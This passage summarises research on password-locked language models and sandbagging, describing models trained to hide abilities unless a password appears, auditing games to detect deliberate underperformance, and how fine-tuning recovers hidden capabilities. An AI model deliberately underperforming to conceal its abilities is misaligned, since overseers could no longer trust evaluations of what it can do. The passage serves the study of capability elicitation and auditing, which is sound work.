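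The password bound assumes black-box access, but a developer can also change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

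Further training on a few good example solutions often fully recovered a model's hidden ability. Training on one ability could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. When the researchers could only grade the model's attempts, without showing it good solutions, training often still worked but was less reliable.

The developer never has to find the password, because each training step adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely, until the model gives them without the password. The experiments do not contradict the password bound, but they show how much the bound's practical relevance depends on treating the model as a black box.

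In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built locked models that resisted attempts to recover their hidden abilities better than earlier ones had. Clever prompts still recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team try to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

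To unlock a model by training, a developer also needs either good solutions or a way to grade attempts, and may have neither for a task beyond human ability. The locks in these experiments were only learned behaviors, and the hidden abilities were still present in the weights. Access to the weights would help a judge much less if the designer had encrypted the useful part of the program.
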